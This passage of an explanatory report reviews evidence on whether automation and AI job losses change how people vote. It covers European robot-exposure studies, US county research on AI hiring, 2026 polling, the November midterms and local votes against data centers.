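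The European evidence is more relevant to AI because it compares individuals. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used each person's age, sex, education and region to predict which occupations they would probably have held before robots spread. They combined these predictions with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. The method can therefore include people who never got the factory job that someone like them would once have had.

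People at the 75th percentile of this measure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to a summary from Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. This is a very large effect, since average support for such parties in the sample was only about 5%. The result held when they controlled for hostility to immigration and for status threat. But less educated men in industrial regions score high on exposure and also tend to support the radical right for other reasons, so the estimate depends on how well the controls separate the effect of exposure from those other reasons.

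Anelli and colleagues point out that automation creates winners and losers within the same area, which comparisons between regions can miss. Their evidence suggests that a technology can change how people vote even where their neighbors are doing well. If that is right, it considerably weakens the argument about geographic concentration.

*We Were the Robots* (2019), an earlier version of the research, also found that left-wing parties gained nothing from automation and that mainstream ones may have lost votes, even though workers at risk tend to want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest this was because unions had weakened and voters no longer believed promises of compensation. They also cite research showing that people often ask for protection from imports when technology has caused the job losses. In one experiment, participants choosing whom to lay off picked more immigrants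 when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

So the third premise could hold in a way its supporters do not expect, if AI takes people's jobs and voters blame foreigners. That would be a political effect of AI but not a backlash against it. Misplaced blame seems less likely now that executives publicly cite AI when they announce layoffs, although the use of robots was also widely known.

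Robots also displaced much the same people as Chinese imports did, namely factory workers without degrees. The studies are good evidence that technology can change how people vote, but poor evidence of how an unemployed analyst would vote.

### What do studies of AI and voting show so far?

Researchers have begun to study AI directly, with conflicting results. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (2025), Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues used millions of job advertisements to measure demand for AI skills in each US county. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose where this demand grew more between 2020 and 2024. They attribute the gain partly to moderate voters who rewarded the party in power for a strong local economy, and partly to educated workers who moved in.

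The study estimates that an increase of about 0.1% in the share of vacancies involving AI raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 points. This effect is surprisingly large, and other differences between the counties probably explain part of it. The Democrats also held the presidency during this period, so the study cannot show whether AI hiring helps the left or whichever party is in office. Most importantly, the study covers a hiring boom, whereas the forecast of a backlash is about job losses.

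*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour* found that Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. It used surveys from 26 countries, most of them conducted before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so jobs lost to chatbots can hardly explain the pattern. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* is more relevant here because it studied graduates. It found that those who felt vulnerable to new technology had different party preferences from those who did not, and were more open to right-wing populists. A degree may therefore not keep voters in the political center. However, feeling vulnerable is not the same as losing a job, and discontented people may be more likely to feel vulnerable.

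In the United States, it is especially hard to predict which way AI job losses would move voters. The China shock helped conservative Republicans mainly in majority-white counties, and one explanation is that hardship strengthened group identity. Many of the workers most exposed to AI are urban graduates who already vote Democratic, and it is not obvious that they would react the same way. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects Democrats to campaign against AI and the big technology companies while Republicans point to economic growth and new blue-collar jobs. Hall is less sure that office workers will be the first to lose their jobs. Their jobs often combine many tasks, and a simpler job may be easier to automate completely, even if AI can do fewer of its tasks today.

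## Has a political backlash to AI job losses begun?

There was little sign of a political backlash to AI job losses by early December 2026. Most Americans were uneasy about AI, and in November voters in dozens of places turned against data centers, the buildings full of computers that run it. But there was no good evidence that job losses from AI had changed how people voted, and it was not clear that AI had put many people out of work.

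Arguments about a backlash often mix up four things: how worried people are about AI, how much it matters to them when they vote, what politicians demand, and whether anyone votes differently as a result. Punitive demands and changed votes count as a backlash, but worry alone does not, because someone can worry about AI for years without doing anything about it.

### The case that it had not begun by May

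In his May essay for Free Systems, Hall argued that American voters were anxious about AI but not yet in revolt. An April Fox News poll asked people to name the most important issue in their own words. The results had no separate category for AI, and only 1% of answers fell under "Other", so at most 1% of respondents could have named it. Similarly, only 6% of senior congressional staffers surveyed that spring for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

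Lawmakers' demands were modest too. Hall collected three years of state bills on AI and found that they focused on near-term problems such as child safety. Most of the bills about work limited how employers could use AI to monitor workers or decide whom to hire and fire. None proposed populist measures against mass job loss. AI companies themselves had suggested more radical ideas, such as OpenAI's 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

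Hall's description was slightly too mild because he thought Senator Bernie Sanders's plans were not yet concrete. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) reports that Sanders released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers. The bill is a concrete and punitive demand from politicians who warn about jobs, though two left-wing members of Congress do not amount to a mass movement.

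### Hall's two-point threshold

Hall predicts that a real backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public story that AI is to blame. He relies on estimates from past presidential elections, in which the president's party lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A two-point rise would therefore lower the party's vote share by about two points, which would turn a tie in a two-party race into a four-point defeat. Hall notes that losing two points of the vote would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. If unemployment rose by five or six points, as it did in the Great Recession, he would expect a Republican wipeout in 2028.

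Hall admits that the two-point threshold is "obviously arbitrary" and that he is speculating. Nothing in the arithmetic makes two points special, since a one-point rise in unemployment would also cost votes and could decide a close election. Voters punish the party in power for a bad economy whatever the cause, so this would be a backlash against AI only if people blamed AI, which is Hall's other condition. The threshold is high compared with most forecasts. The economists who expected 6% unemployment in 2030 if AI advances rapidly were predicting a rise of less than two points, unless unemployment starts at 4% or lower.

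Past recessions are also a weak guide because output usually fell while unemployment rose. The estimates can't show what voters do when jobs disappear while the economy keeps growing, as the AI companies predict. The China shock did combine growth with job losses, but on a much smaller scale. Growth might soften the reaction, since people who kept their jobs and owned shares would be better off and might reward the president's party. Or it might make people shut out of the boom angrier, as Hall expects. He points out that the Great Depression hurt the financial elite as well as farmers and the unemployed, which helped make the New Deal possible. An AI boom would not hurt that elite.

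### How many jobs has AI cost?

In the spring of 2026, neither of Hall's conditions had been met. He found almost no trace of AI in the national employment figures. Recent graduates had slightly higher unemployment than workers in general, a reversal of the usual pattern, but that reversal began in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

The most direct count of AI job losses is still from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which linked about 55,000 layoffs in 2025 to AI. The US labor force is roughly 170 million people, so a two-percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate would put about 3.4 million more people out of work, about 60 times the number of those layoffs.

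This comparison is rough. Many people who are laid off soon find other work. But the count leaves out jobs that employers stop filling, and those may matter most to young people. Because the count was rising in 2026, the 2025 figure may also understate what voters had experienced by November.

### Worry and importance in the polls since summer

Worry about AI remained widespread. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A September poll by Quinnipiac University found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

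How important AI seems to Americans depends heavily on the question. Gallup (2026) regularly asks them to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Between January and July, no more than 1% named advancing technology in any month, and in July only 1% named unemployment. The AP-NORC poll in October instead let people pick several issues that were important to their vote. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% included AI, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the Iran war. Comparing the two polls doesn't show how much concern about AI grew after July, because only the second let people choose many issues. In both, AI came far behind the economy.

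In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. That leaves room for a politician to take up the issue if job losses grow.

### The November midterms

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. They took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Exit polls by CBS News (2026) suggest that economic issues hurt the Republicans.

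AI seems to have decided few votes directly. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. But Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

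Other accounts give AI a larger role. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes them as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. The exit polls therefore can't show how many people switched sides over the issue, and many opponents would have voted Democratic anyway.

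The defeats of pro-AI candidates are also weak evidence of a backlash. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were AI "boosters". Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reported that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's political spending groups lost. But Republicans were losing nationwide, and they tend to be friendlier to data centers than Democrats. A fairer test would compare boosters with other Republicans in equally close races.

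Some candidates clearly thought the issue would help them. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews unseated Senator Darline Graham after running ads that called Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data center than living costs. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, told supporters "I do not work for data centers", one of several such lines in Hendrix (2026), *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*.

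According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a webinar a week after the election that young union members in Michigan were afraid of training for years and taking on debt, only for AI to eliminate the work. When the moderator asked what policymakers could do about this, Mamo said he didn't think they had a robust set of answers yet. Voters can't easily turn that fear into a demand without a proposal to support or oppose.

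### Data centers are a different fight

The opposition to data centers is a backlash. Opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

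But the main complaints are about electricity bills, water and the local environment, not lost jobs. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects in September, up from 41% a year earlier. Hall cites the writer Matthew Yglesias, who thinks the movement has more to do with people not wanting large buildings nearby than with AI.

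That explanation is probably too narrow. Persily thinks wider anxieties about AI affect how people see data centers, and participants in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" places where nobody really works. But it would be a mistake to treat these votes as a response to unemployment. If anything, they fit Autor's idea that harm is easier to oppose when it has a location, since a town can vote against a data center but not against a hiring freeze in offices across the country.

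### What are politicians in other countries saying?

Chueri and Törnberg examined 1,514,950 speeches in 33 national parliaments, including the US House, from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation and found 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out the 5,317 about AI and work, and classified what each speaker expected AI to do and what they wanted done about it. On a sample of 538 speeches, the model's judgments of relevance matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

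Politicians are talking about AI and work more, but still not much. Speeches on AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those that discussed work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches that discussed both AI and work therefore rose from about 0.2% of all speeches to about 0.6%.

Support for AI adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed, compared with 21.8% for regulation and restriction, 20.6% for training and only 2.3% for compensating workers. In about nine in ten radical-left speeches that expressed a clear view of AI's effects, speakers called it a threat to work. Radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity, much as mainstream conservatives did, even though earlier research found that workers threatened by automation were more likely to vote for the radical right.

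This is evidence against a backlash led by the radical right, at least so far. But parties can change their position quickly if voters do, and these speeches predate large job losses.

### Do people who feel threatened by AI vote for populists?

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. He asked them how likely they thought AI was to replace them within ten years. He then compared their answers with their intention to vote for a right-wing or populist party, separately for workers who mainly valued their job for its pay, purpose, community or status.

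He found no statistically significant link in any of the four groups. The largest estimate was for workers motivated by status, among whom a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived threat was associated with about 10% higher odds of supporting such a party. The margin of error runs from about 4% lower odds to 27% higher, so a moderate effect is still possible.

Expecting to be replaced was also a poor measure of fear. Among workers who expected AI to take their job, about half of those motivated by purpose, community or status thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry. People who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were more negative about AI's effect on politics, and in Britain they were more likely to call the system "rigged". Jacobs stresses that these are only correlations, and pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politics.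 The survey measured expectations, so it cannot show how people vote after they lose a job.

### What would a direct test need?

Repeating the 2020 study for AI would first require a measure of jobs lost to AI in each commuting zone. Customs records track imports from China, but no agency counts the workers replaced by AI. Exposure scores don't measure these losses, and the county study by Antoniades and colleagues measured hiring instead.

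Researchers would also need a source of variation in AI exposure that is unrelated to local politics. They could try AI adoption by the same industries in other countries, much as Autor and colleagues used other countries' imports from China. But the places most exposed to AI have many graduates and were already changing politically for other reasons, so it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of education.

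Finally, the test would need results from several elections, including some from before AI spread, to check whether the affected places were already moving in one direction. The China shock did not change House results until 2010, and Americans have voted in only two national elections since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.
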